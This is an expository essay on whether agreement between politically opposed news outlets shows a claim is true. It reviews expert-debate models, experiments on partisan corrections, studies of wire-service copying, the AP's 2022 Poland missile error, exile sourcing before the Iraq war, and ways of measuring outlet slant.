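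In this model, agreement is informative because the second adviser knew the truth, could have objected, and would have gained by objecting to a lie. The method works however biased the first adviser is. It fails when the need is above 0.8, because a successful objection would have to propose a figure above 1, which the council would never spend. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that the experts may reveal the whole truth in an extended debate that allows rebuttals.

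In the 1999 version, Krishna and Morgan also consider extremists, experts who would prefer the highest or lowest possible spending whatever the need. On the council's scale, this means a bias of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two opposed extremists reveal nothing, at least in the equilibria considered, where a higher need never leads to lower spending. The threat of an objection no longer works, because no figure that the council would accept is high enough to deter an extremist from objecting. One extremist can still be useful if the more moderate adviser speaks second. Krishna and Morgan's real example of an uninformative debate is the television show *Crossfire*, which paired avowed extremists from the right and left. The result is a reason not to choose the most hostile pair of outlets available, though the abstract of the published version omits it and says only that consulting two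 opposed experts always helps.

### When evidence is costly to find or publish

News outlets can seldom invent documents safely, but they can leave them out, and finding them costs money. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) models experts under similar conditions. Each expert decides how much to investigate, publishes evidence that helps their cause, and claims to have found nothing when the evidence is unhelpful. In this model, adding a second expert, even an opposed one, reduces the first expert's incentive to investigate.

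In this argument, when an expert produces no evidence, the decision maker suspects that the expert is hiding something unfavourable. An expert who could have found favourable evidence would consider this suspicion mistaken. If other experts are also reporting, the first expert expects their reports to partly correct it. The first expert therefore loses less by not investigating, so each expert investigates less.

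An invented example shows how one expert can be better than two. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and evidence settles the matter once found. A lone expert who wants people to believe the claim finds the evidence 90% of the time. A reader who believes the claim only when the expert produces evidence will always be right when it is false and will be right 90% of the time when it is true, which averages to 95%. Now add an opponent, and suppose each expert finds the evidence only 60% of the time. If the claim is true, only its supporter publishes the evidence, and if it is false, only its opponent does. The reader learns the truth 60% of the time and otherwise has to guess, and so is right 80% of the time.

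The lone expert is useful here only because the reader knows the expert was looking for evidence and treats silence as a sign that the claim is false. News readers often don't know what an outlet investigated. The general result also assumes that an expert's reward rises in proportion to the decision maker's belief. *Dynamic Expert Incentives* (Wong and Yang, 2018) finds an exception when two experts with the same bias work over time. When the more efficient expert finds nothing, the decision maker grows more sceptical, which can motivate the less efficient expert to start looking.

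*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) examines when biased sources publish evidence they already have. In its model, a source might publish evidence against its own interest because silence can look worse. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and knows that an outlet wants it believed. The outlet has evidence half the time, and that evidence is equally likely to justify any probability from 0% to 100%. If publishing and hiding evidence are both free, the model's formula implies that the outlet will publish anything that leaves the reader at about 41% or higher. For example, it will publish evidence that lowers the reader's estimate to 45%, because silence would lower it to 41%. If the reader thinks the outlet has evidence 90% of the time, the cutoff falls to 24%.

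The outlet therefore admits mildly damaging facts and hides the most damaging ones. This may be one reason the facts that opposed outlets agree on can be as modest as those in Verity's story about Cameroon.

If the outlet faces a penalty for publishing equal to losing ten percentage points of the reader's belief, the cutoff rises from 41% to 52%, and the outlet no longer publishes anything that hurts its case. If it faces the same penalty for hiding evidence instead, the cutoff falls to 32%. Adding another source, allied or opposed, makes the first source publish less when publishing is penalized and more when hiding is penalized. When publishing is penalized, the reader can even be worse off with two opposed sources than with one. When hiding is penalized, or neither is, an additional source always helps the reader.

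The paper's example of a penalty for hiding evidence is the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of deaths and injuries. News outlets face few such fines, but they can lose their reputation if readers learn that they buried a story. Publishing a damaging investigation is also a burden, since it takes reporters' time and legal review and may anger the audience. The model treats the penalty for hiding and the burden of publishing as fixed, but a rival outlet could change both. If the right-leaning outlet expects the left-leaning outlet to publish the records of the hidden donation, ignoring them becomes riskier. This is most plausible when the records are public, and much less so when the story depends on one confidential source whom only the right-leaning outlet knows.

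### How far do news outlets fit these models?

The bridge example assumes that both advisers know the exact need, that everyone knows their biases and that the council hears them both. Outlets often know different parts of a story, and many readers follow only one side, so they would never see the other side's objections, which are supposed to keep the side they follow honest. Krishna and Morgan accept that real experts are neither perfectly nor identically informed. In a variant of their model where the two experts speak at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which perfectly informed experts reveal everything, but it disappears if they make even tiny errors in observing the truth.

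Opposed interests also don't protect against a mistake that both sides make. If two opposed outlets both believe the misinformed deputy mayor, neither has a reason to object to the other's report.

The version with costly evidence seems closer to journalism, where leaving out evidence is easier than forging it and investigation is expensive. But the experts in the model care only about influence and the cost of their work. Outlets also want audiences and prestige, and a reporter who expects a rival to find a story may work harder to publish first, so competition could increase investigation, contrary to the model.

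*Markets for (concealable) information* (Michelucci and Miettinen, 2026) models experts who want both profit and influence, and who sell information to customers already leaning towards one of two decisions. If customers' leanings are spread evenly, a biased monopolist has no incentive to withhold anything. If they are uneven, the monopolist can influence decisions by withholding information, and what it withholds depends on whether the customers are mostly moderate or polarised. An outlet's willingness to publish information that hurts its own side may therefore depend on its readers as well as its owners.

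### Do people find reports against interest persuasive?

People seem to give extra weight to statements against interest. In 2009 opponents of President Obama's health care bill claimed that it would create "death panels" to decide who deserved care. The plan in fact included payments to doctors for advising patients about end-of-life options. In May 2010 Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested ways of correcting the rumour in an online survey of 1,701 American adults. A 1985 model by Randall Calvert had already supported giving such statements extra weight. In the model, a biased adviser is especially informative when rejecting a policy they would be expected to favour.

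Berinsky randomly assigned the participants to five groups. A control group read no story, and another read only quotations that spread the rumour. The other three groups read the rumour with a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Two of these groups also read a quotation rejecting the rumour, one from the Republican senator John Isakson and the other from the Democratic representative Earl Blumenauer. Both politicians had helped draft the provisions on end-of-life advice. Berinsky then asked everyone whether the law required elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with government officials.

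Cooperman, in *How to Handle Rumors*, gives the results for the 876 participants who passed both of the survey's attention checks:

| What participants read | Rejected the rumour | Accepted it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 17% | 36% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| The same, with the Republican quotation | 69% | 15% | 16% |
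| The same, with the Democratic quotation | 60% | 17% | 24% |

The Republican quotation raised rejection by nine percentage points over the non-partisan correction alone, while the Democratic quotation did not raise it. Most of the change came from people who would otherwise have been unsure. The Republican correction also had the largest effect among Republicans and among Democrats, though these groups were small. In a separate check with 1,354 people, the two quotations seemed equally strong, so the wording probably doesn't explain the result.

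The evidence that the speaker's party mattered is still weak. The difference between the Republican and Democratic corrections was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), and the difference between the Republican and non-partisan ones was only marginal (p = 0.068). Among all participants, including the inattentive ones, the three corrections had similar effects. When Berinsky reinterviewed 699 of the attentive participants about a week later, rejection in the Republican group had fallen by about ten points, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

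A second experiment, with 1,000 people in October 2010, used only the Republican correction. Of those who read only the rumour, 48% rejected it, compared with 54% of those who read only the correction and 60% of those who read both. A month later, neither correction group differed significantly from the rumour-only group. Without a Democratic correction for comparison, this experiment can't show how much the senator's party contributed.

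Isakson's statement was also less clearly against his interest than it looks. It hurt his party's campaign against the law, but he had helped write the provisions that the rumour misrepresented, so he had a reason to defend them. Participants who noticed only his party may have trusted his statement too much.

These experiments measured persuasion, and every correction in them was true. They can't show whether a false statement against interest would be just as persuasive, or how often such statements are accurate. Measuring their accuracy would require collecting statements against interest and checking them.

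Corrections that go against the speaker's partisan interest may be rare. Berinsky examined the 52 evening news stories that mentioned death panels on ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN and Fox between 2009 and 2012. Only 10% included a correction from a Republican, while 30% included one from a Democrat.

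## How often do opposed outlets rest on the same source?

An outlet with opposed interests has a reason to expose a rival's false story, but it will do so only if it investigates the story independently. Often both outlets have bought the story from the same *wire service*, or news agency, which gathers news and sells it to other outlets. *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) traces these agencies to the 1830s, when newspapers set them up jointly to make foreign reporting cheaper and broader. The Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse now sell to outlets around the world, and many countries also have a national agency.

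An agency reporter files a story, an editor approves it, and the agency sends the text to all its subscribers. Each subscriber can run the whole text, cut it from the end, add a local opening or write a new headline. If the agency corrects the story, it sends out the correction, but each subscriber has to apply it.

Outlets of every political leaning use this service because it is faster and much cheaper than employing correspondents. An agency with customers on both sides also has a commercial reason to avoid obvious slant in its copy. Boumans and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that editors rarely question an agency's accuracy. Horne and Adalı's *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018), a study of 92 mostly American sites, found full AP articles on both mainstream sites and "alternative" ones, a group that included conspiracy sites.

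Newspapers with a common owner also share articles, and outlets license columns and features from one another, which is called *syndication*. Some partisan publishers, such as the Daily Caller News Foundation, which is linked to the conservative American site the Daily Caller, offer their articles free to any publisher with a large enough audience. Horne and Adalı found that the site True Pundit had reprinted more than 160 Daily Caller articles in about three months. This reprinting matters less for the agreement rule because both sites are on the right.

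### How much news is copied?

The most complete measurement comes from *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2019), which used everything that French news media published online in 2013. Software grouped the articles by event and ordered them by publication time to show who had each story first and how quickly others followed. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in less than four minutes, which leaves almost no time to check anything.

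According to the working paper *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017), only 32.6% of the online content was original, but original content made up 57.8% of what French readers consumed. If a language model's developers or search tools collect every article they can find, the model would encounter a larger share of copied text than those readers did.

Boumans and colleagues measured how much Dutch news came from ANP, the country's only remaining national news agency. They compared the 119,452 stories ANP released in 2014 with 247,161 articles from three newspapers, their websites and the online-only site Nu.nl. They counted an article as agency copy if most of its content matched an ANP story from the same day or the two days before. By this test, 48% of the articles rested mainly on ANP.

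In print, the share was 16% for de Volkskrant, the largest quality newspaper, 12% for the popular De Telegraaf and 48% for the free paper Metro. Online, it averaged 68% and reached 75% at Nu.nl. Most of the online copies were nearly word for word. These figures are conservative because they leave out articles that used only a little agency text.

Readers could not always tell when an article used agency copy. De Telegraaf never credited the agency, in print or online, while the print edition of de Volkskrant credited it in 70% of the articles that used agency copy. Comparing headlines doesn't help much either, because Horne and Adalı found that 58% of republished articles had a different headline.

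British newspapers seem to rely even more on outside material. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) found most articles in the UK's national press relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public relations material. This measure is broader than the Dutch one because it includes press releases and articles that reworked their source. Boumans found three nearly verbatim copies of press releases among 19,985 Dutch newspaper articles about organisations.

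Metales and colleagues also made their own measurement, using a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 outlets, dated 2017 to 2019, in the public collection CC-News. A program broke the beginning of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linked articles from different outlets when they shared enough sequences. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The linked articles formed 12,243 groups of near-copies, called *chains*. Of these, 7,550 contained only two outlets and 835 contained six or more.

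The figure of 18.9% is a lower bound, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and the program misses thoroughly reworded copies. If a story appeared at exactly two outlets and one article was in the sample, there was only about a 28% chance that the other was too. The program recognised 92% of articles that the researchers had edited lightly, as newspapers edit agency copy, but none that a language model had rewritten.

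To find out why articles matched, Metales and colleagues classified 150 of the linked pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs | Share of the 123 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same agency story | 52 | 42% |
| Same owner | 40 | 33% |
| Syndication | 22 | 18% |
| Same press release | 8 | 7% |
| One outlet republished another's article | 1 | 1% |
| Error by the program | 27 | |

All the errors came from standard text that unrelated articles shared, such as login pages and paywall notices. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing its answers. They always agreed with each other on whether the two articles were really connected, though not always on why.

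Agency stories and press releases made up about half of the real cases. These kinds of copying are the most likely to link opposed outlets, because agencies and press officers deal with both sides. Papers with the same owner can differ politically, but I think they usually don't.

Articles can share a source even when their wording differs. Metales and colleagues chose a smaller set of 250 pairs of articles from different outlets that seemed to cover the same event but had little text in common. The two labellers agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and that 63 came from the same source, such as one agency story or press release that both outlets had reworked. In roughly two out of five of the pairs they could classify as covering the same event, a reader who counted both articles would have counted one source twice. This share may not be typical of news, because the researchers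 selected pairs with similar headlines and several names in common.

These figures measure different things. The French figure is a share of content, the Dutch figure is a share of articles that rest on a single agency, and the CC-News figure is a share of articles with a detectable partner in an incomplete sample. None of them can be used as the value of *c*, the probability of a shared story in the earlier formula. That value matters because raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the likelihood ratio for two reports from 24 to about 15.

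### Does copying cross political lines?

The agreement rule depends on how often two reports of the same claim, one from a left outlet and one from a right outlet, come from the same original source. None of these studies measured that, and no other research appears to have done so.

Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Different Spirals of Sameness*, come closest. They collected 713,000 articles from 194 mainstream and alternative sites between February and November 2018, and linked each near-identical copy to an earlier article. An algorithm then sorted the sites into five communities according to how much they copied from one another. The researchers labelled the communities afterwards, using outside ratings of each site's politics and credibility. Three of the communities were mostly American:

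| Copied pairs | Right-wing and conspiracy sites | US mainstream sites | Left-wing blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing and conspiracy sites | 2,133 | 2,477 | 225 |
| US mainstream sites | | 5,405 | 66 |
| Left-wing blogs | | | 266 |

Of the other two communities, one consisted largely of British mainstream sites and the other of Russian and conspiracy sites. Across all five, 78% of the copied pairs joined sites in the same community. The algorithm grouped sites because they copied each other, so most of the copying was bound to fall within communities. The figure therefore doesn't show that opposed outlets seldom copy each other, which would have supported the agreement rule.

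The communities also don't match political sides very well. The algorithm put The New York Times, The Atlantic and the left-leaning channel MSNBC among the right-wing sites because right-wing sites copied them so often. Left-wing blogs copied these three outlets too, so some of the 225 pairs that seem to join left and right actually join two outlets on the left. The algorithm also grouped One America News Network (OANN), a right-wing American channel, with mainstream British outlets, probably because it reprints so much from Reuters.

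The large number of pairs between mainstream and right-wing sites is also misleading. The Drudge Report, which collects stories from elsewhere, accounted for 2,038 of the 2,477 pairs. Most of the pairs that didn't involve Drudge or the Western Journal, another heavy copier, were speeches by Donald Trump or reports of something he had said.

A more basic problem is that Horne and colleagues traced each copy to one earlier article. If a left-wing and a right-wing site both reprinted the same Reuters article, the count would normally pair each site with Reuters but not with each other. It would therefore miss the shared sourcing that would mislead someone who relied on the two sites' agreement.

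Opposed outlets sometimes rely on the same source. In September 2018 Reuters reported that Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault, had agreed to testify in the Senate. The right-wing network OANN reprinted the story in full, and the left-wing magazine Mother Jones used part of its text. The report was true, and the AP had its own version, so a reader who trusted the agreement would not have been misled. Still, OANN and Mother Jones together provided little more evidence than Reuters alone.

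Two months later The Guardian reported that Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign manager, had held secret talks with Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Text from the story appeared in all five communities, including on the left-wing Daily Kos and the right-wing Hot Air. Both men denied the report, and five weeks later nobody had confirmed it. Right-wing and conspiracy sites soon published articles attacking the story, so ideological opposition did eventually produce the scrutiny that the agreement rule relies on. A program that counted matching text on the first day would have missed these attacks, and it might also have counted a site that quoted the story to criticise it as agreeing with it.

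Research on which topics outlets cover doesn't show how often opposed outlets rely on the same source. *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared headlines about the candidates on hundreds of American news sites. Left-leaning and right-leaning sites largely covered the same topics, though less so in 2020 than in 2016. But two sites that both write about a candidate's health may disagree on the facts, or may agree because they took them from the same news agency.

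Individual cases can't provide the missing figure either, but they show how opposed outlets come to repeat the same error. The two below are well documented because the errors were serious enough for journalists to investigate.

### The missile in Poland

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members are committed to respond to an attack on any of them, so it mattered a great deal who had fired it.

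Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* describes internal messages that show how quickly the AP published an alert based on one source. At 1:32 pm in Washington, the reporter James LaPorta told colleagues that a senior US intelligence official had said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. He added that a senior AP manager had vetted the official. An editor asked whether they needed confirmation from another source, and LaPorta replied that the decision was above his pay grade. Another editor decided to publish, and the alert went out at 1:41.

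The manager had previously approved the official as a source but knew nothing about this story. AP policy normally requires a second source for information from an anonymous one. It makes an exception for an authoritative person whose information is so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question, according to the agency's own account, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022). Semafor found no sign in the messages that the editors had looked for a second source before publishing.

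A fuller version of the story, the Associated Press' *AP source* (2022), did cite "a second person", who confirmed that apparent Russian missiles had struck Poland. Semafor suggests that the first tip may have accurately described what senior officials believed in the minutes after the explosion. If the second person also relied on those first official assessments, the confirmation would have repeated the original mistake.

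The alert reached thousands of outlets. Reuters repeated it and credited the AP. Ukrainska Pravda's *US intel confirms Russian missiles entered Polish territory* (2022) attributed the claim to "US intelligence sources", although it cited only the AP's single official. The progressive American site Common Dreams (2022) also relied on the AP report.

Minutes after the AP's alert, a Fox News broadcast cited a "senior U.S. official" and reports on the ground for the claim that a Russian missile had hit Poland, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, a reprint of a Washington Post article. Fox's official may have been the AP's source, another person with the same early assessment, or someone with separate information. Neither outlet named its source, so their audiences could not find out which.

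Within hours, a left-wing site and a right-wing channel had carried the same false claim. A reader who compared only American outlets by their politics would have found the agreement the rule requires. But one of the two sides in this dispute was Russia, and the AP's own story included a denial from its defence ministry. Verity's definition requires agreement between opposite sides of the controversy, so it would have excluded the claim if Verity's editors had counted Russian sources as a side.

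Shortly after midnight that night, the AP warned newsrooms that three US officials contradicted the story. On Wednesday afternoon it replaced the article with a notice, the Associated Press' *Correction* (2022), which explained that the missiles were Russian-made but that Ukraine had most likely fired them in its own defence. The AP dismissed LaPorta the following Monday. In September 2023 Poland's justice minister announced that prosecutors had reached an "unequivocal opinion" that the missile was Ukrainian, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Says Missile That Killed 2 in 2022 Was Ukrainian* (2023).

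Common Dreams corrected its copy after a week, but a student newspaper's website kept the early AP text without the correction. Anyone who collected articles about the explosion could therefore still find the false report after AP had withdrawn it.

### Iraq's supposed weapons

Many reporters who covered Iraq before the American invasion of March 2003 did their own interviews and wrote their own articles, but they often interviewed people supplied by the same organisation. A program that searched for copied text would have treated much of this work as independent.

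That organisation was the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The US government gave it about $33 million between March 2000 and May 2003. In June 2002, to show the US Congress what it was doing with the money, the INC submitted a list of 108 news stories that it said contained information from its programme for collecting intelligence.

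McCollam (2004), in *How Chalabi Played the Press*, read all 108 stories, which appeared between October 2001 and May 2002 in outlets including The New York Times, The New Yorker, The Wall Street Journal, Fox News and several British papers. About a quarter of the stories had little to do with the INC's campaign, and some questioned its evidence. The rest advanced almost every claim that later became part of the Bush administration's case for war. McCollam counted at least six defectors behind the INC's material, though the group admitted to three.

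Three of them show how one person's account could look like several reports:

| Defector | Main claim | Where it appeared | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabah Khodada | Iraq trained Islamist hijackers at a camp called Salman Pak | A Washington Post column and The New York Times | By 2004 the consensus was that the camp trained Iraqi commandos against terrorism |
| Adnan al-Haideri | Iraq had secret weapons sites beneath hospitals and behind palaces | The New York Times, then outlets around the world | Nobody found the sites |
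| Mohammed Harith | Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons | CBS's *60 Minutes* and Vanity Fair | Nobody found the laboratories |

The list shows that the opposed outlets had a supplier in common, but it doesn't prove that each pair made the same claim, and McCollam doesn't match every outlet to every defector. Jonathan Landay, who first reported the list's existence, gave a stronger account in On the Media's *Chalabi in Charge*. He said the stories relied largely on interviews with the same defectors, and that the AP and Agence France-Presse then circulated some of those stories further.

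Many of the original articles disclosed the INC's role or warned that the reporter could not verify the claims, but outlets that repeated the claims often left the warnings out. For example, news outlets around the world repeated al-Haideri's story largely without the qualifications The New York Times had included.

Reporters also tried to check what the defectors told them, but the people they asked had often heard it from the same exiles. The New York Times' *NYTimes explains its flawed Iraq reporting* (2004), the editors' May 2004 review of their coverage, says that American officials who wanted to intervene had often "eagerly confirmed" the exiles' accounts. Those officials later acknowledged that they had sometimes fallen for the exiles' misinformation. A reporter who called the Pentagon to confirm a defector's story could therefore hear the same story again and mistake it for corroboration.

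The same problem affected the government's own evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deepening Doubts on Iraq*, President Bush cited "three Iraqi defectors" as sources for the claim about mobile laboratories in his 2003 State of the Union address. The INC's spokesman told McCollam that his group had supplied only one of the four sources on the laboratories. Intelligence officials believed that another source, code-named Curveball, was the brother of an INC official, which the INC denied. If the officials were right, even a careful count would have overstated the number of independent sources.

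The outlets on both sides were getting their evidence from an organisation that wanted a war. These articles would have been especially misleading to a reader who gives extra weight to reports against interest. The New York Times seemed to have little reason to help a Republican administration make its case, so its story about secret weapons sites might have looked like strong evidence.

### When both parties' officials agree

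Reporters covering foreign policy depend on officials even when no exile group is involved, because officials have access to intelligence and make the decisions. The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists therefore *index* their coverage to official debate. On this view, the range of opinion in the news depends on how much leading politicians disagree, whatever other people think.

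This would be a serious problem for the agreement rule. The rule depends on a left-leaning outlet challenging claims that suit the right, which the outlet usually does by quoting politicians on its own side. If those politicians accept a claim, or prefer not to dispute it, the outlet has nobody prominent to quote against it. Both sides' outlets then report the claim, and their agreement reflects a consensus among officials who may all have relied on the same intelligence.

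Coverage of Iraq partly fits this account. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino's *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010) analysed all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC from 1 August 2002 to 19 March 2003. The networks quoted Bush administration officials most often, and their coverage overall favoured the case for war. They gave very little attention to anti-war groups and Democrats who opposed the war.

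But the same study found considerable foreign opposition, which counts against the idea that the news merely repeated a consensus in Washington. Michael Massing had complained in The New York Review of Books that journalists "shut out" people with dissenting views. CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI* reports that Guardino and Hayes, in an earlier analysis of ABC and CBS, found that 34% of quotations supported the war, 35% were neutral and 30% opposed it. Nearly all the opposition came from foreigners, including Iraqi officials and governments that favoured diplomacy.

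*Influence from Abroad*, by Hayes and Guardino, argues that these foreign critics led many Democrats and independents to oppose the war even though the American political elite supported it. Republicans and Democrats were more divided over the invasion than over the start of any other major war in modern American history. This division would be hard to explain if Americans had heard only from a united political class.

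Indexing also fits the domestic coverage imperfectly. In October 2002, 133 members of the House of Representatives and 23 senators voted against authorising the war, so Congress contained more opposition than the networks' choice of speakers suggested. A supporter of the theory could reply that journalists pay attention to officials in proportion to their power, and that these members had lost the vote. If news coverage and official opinion do move together, part of the reason may be that politicians respond to the press.

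I think the foreign opposition weakens the strict version of the theory, in which only domestic officials set the limits of debate. It does little to support the agreement rule, because most of the foreign critics were officials too, and opposing an invasion is different from denying that Iraq had weapons. A French minister could argue for more inspections while believing that the inspectors would find something. Counting quotations for and against the war therefore doesn't show how often viewers heard anyone dispute the factual claims. The Iraqi government did dispute them, and its description of Salman Pak as a counterterrorism camp matched the later consensus, but few American readers would have accepted its word.

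More credible disagreement came from inside the US government, where officials at the CIA and the State Department distrusted the INC. According to McCollam, experienced reporters knew this. Some journalists made use of it. Landay and his colleagues at the Knight Ridder newspapers showed that many of the defectors' stories were suspect, and Michael Isikoff of Newsweek met Khodada but declined to write about his claims because he could not evaluate them. The useful disagreement was between government agencies, so a reader who compared left-leaning outlets with right-leaning ones would probably have missed it.

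## How do researchers decide that two outlets are opposed?

Anyone who applies the agreement rule first has to sort outlets into sides. General reputation is enough for Fox News and MSNBC, but not for most of the regional newspapers and foreign broadcasters that a language model might find in a search. Researchers measure an outlet's slant by comparing its text with politicians' speech, looking at its audience, asking people to rate it, or having a language model score its articles. These methods can give different results, so whether a claim satisfies the rule sometimes depends on the method chosen.

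### Comparing outlets with politicians

Researchers can place outlets on a political scale by comparing them with politicians, whose votes show where they stand. In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo (2005) counted how often members of the US Congress cited 200 think tanks and campaign groups in their speeches, and how often 20 news outlets cited the same groups. For the outlets, they left out editorials and any citation that criticised a group or gave it a political label. Each outlet received the score of a member of Congress who cited the groups in the same proportions.

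The scores come from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation that grades members of Congress on their votes. On the scale Groseclose and Milyo used, the average Republican scored 16, the average Democrat 84 and the average voter about 50. In their model, the probability that an outlet with score *c* cites group *j* is:

exp(*aⱼ* + *bⱼc*) / [the sum of exp(*aₖ* + *bₖc*) over all groups *k*]

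Here *aⱼ* reflects how often speakers cite the group regardless of their ideology, and *bⱼ* reflects how much its appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal. The estimate of *b* was 0.038 for the Brookings Institution and 0.026 for the more conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI). The ratio of Brookings citations to AEI citations should therefore be about 27% higher at an outlet scoring 70 than at one scoring 50.

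Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the average voter, including The New York Times at 73.7. Only the Washington Times (35.4) and Fox News' *Special Report* (39.7) scored to the right. The choice of midpoint determines which pairs the agreement rule treats as opposed. If the centre is the average voter, there are 36 opposed pairs, each of which includes one of those two right-scoring outlets. If the centre is the average outlet, at 62.6, eight outlets are on the right and there are 96 opposed pairs, one of which is The New York Times and CNN's *NewsNight*.

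The news pages of The Wall Street Journal scored as the most liberal of all, at 85.1. Groseclose and Milyo defend this result by arguing that the paper has long kept its news pages separate from its conservative editorial page. If they are right, the same newspaper could be on either side, depending on whether a claim appeared in its news pages or on its editorial page.

Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, objects that politicians usually cite groups to support a position, while reporters may cite them for expertise on a technical question. If more of the recognised experts work at left-leaning groups, even neutral reporters will look liberal. The outlets' data also cover different periods, and the Journal's score is based on only four months of 2002.

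The results may also depend heavily on one group, the National Taxpayers Union. Members of Congress cited it 566 times, more than any other group, but the outlets cited it only 63 times. According to the economics site VoxEU, John Gasper found that the liberal bias essentially disappears when this group is left out.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared language instead of citations. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched that year's Congressional Record for phrases that one party used much more than the other. They found 1,000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* They then measured whether the language of news coverage in 433 newspapers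 was closer to that of Republicans or Democrats.

This method assumes that a newspaper leans towards the party whose phrases it uses, which isn't always true. The Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, often used "African American", which in Congress is a strong sign of a liberal speaker. Its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, so Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded it.

They also excluded Associated Press stories, partly because some newspapers don't archive them. This makes sense for measuring what each newspaper writes itself. But for the agreement rule, it means that two newspapers can count as opposed even if they fill most of their pages with the same agency text.

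If both methods measure slant, they should rank outlets similarly. Nyhan reports that the two methods' scores for the six outlets they share had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rises to 0.94 without The Wall Street Journal, but falls to −0.90 if the Washington Times is removed instead. The 0.94 is mostly due to both methods placing the Washington Times to the right of the other papers. Six outlets are too few to show which method is better, though Nyhan considers the phrase method the better starting point.

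Neither method measures accuracy. Groseclose and Milyo stress that a slanted outlet can be entirely honest, because most slant comes from choosing which true facts to report.

### Measuring the audience

Researchers can also judge an outlet by its readers. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, An and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that places outlets close together if many of the same people follow them on Twitter. Other measures compare how often Democrats and Republicans read or share an outlet's articles. These methods don't require anyone to interpret the articles, but they assume that people choose news that matches their politics.

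Gentzkow and Shapiro found some support for this assumption, since right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in more Republican neighbourhoods, even within one city. But differences in the politics of potential readers explained only about 20% of the variation in newspapers' slant. People also read newspapers because of where they live, so a moderate paper in a Democratic city and a moderate paper in a Republican town could look opposed.

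Audience measures can give two copies of the same text different scores, which is a more serious problem for the agreement rule. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet publish the same agency article, Democrats will mostly read one copy and Republicans the other. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, give this as a reason to measure content. A program that used audience scores could mistake the two copies for agreement between political opponents.

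### Ratings by panels and editors

Most readers who look up an outlet's slant will find a rating from a company such as AllSides. AllSides surveys people of different politics, who rate an outlet's articles without knowing the source, and combines the results with a review by a politically mixed panel. When AllSides reviewed Verity, the panel placed the site slightly left of centre, at −0.33, while the survey result was slightly right of centre, at 0.28. Respondents on the right thought Verity leaned left, while every other group thought it leaned right. The overall score therefore averages opposite judgements, though all were close to the centre.

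A "center" rating is also ambiguous. AllSides gives it both to outlets that show little predictable bias and to outlets whose left-leaning and right-leaning articles balance out. AllSides doesn't rate accuracy.

Ad Fontes Media, another ratings company, has three people rate each article, one each from the left, centre and right. A critic at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, asked why its chart placed The New York Times to the left of the conspiracy podcast *TrueAnon*, and why Joe Rogan's podcast looked more centrist than The Wall Street Journal. The company replied in *What the Poynter Critique Misses about the Media Bias Chart* that the critic misunderstood what a position on the chart means. In *Is the Media Bias Chart…Biased?*, it accepts that its staff are biased but argues that biased people can still produce something useful.

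*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by fact-checkers, rates outlets on 16 policy areas, including abortion, taxes, the military and gun rights. The website defines a left and a right position on each. This makes the reasons for a rating clearer, but a single overall label leaves them out. An outlet that leans left on the environment and right on the military might be rated as centrist, even though it has a clear side on both.

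Joan Donovan, a journalism professor at Boston University, complained in the Columbia Journalism Review article *Bias Busters* (2025) that some raters act like a referee "in a game that has very few rules". AllSides' editor in chief, Henry Brechter, told the magazine that his company's system is "too confined to the left/right binary". AllSides earns most of its revenue from services to clients such as Newsweek and the Associated Press, which could create a conflict of interest when it rates them.

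### Scoring articles with language models

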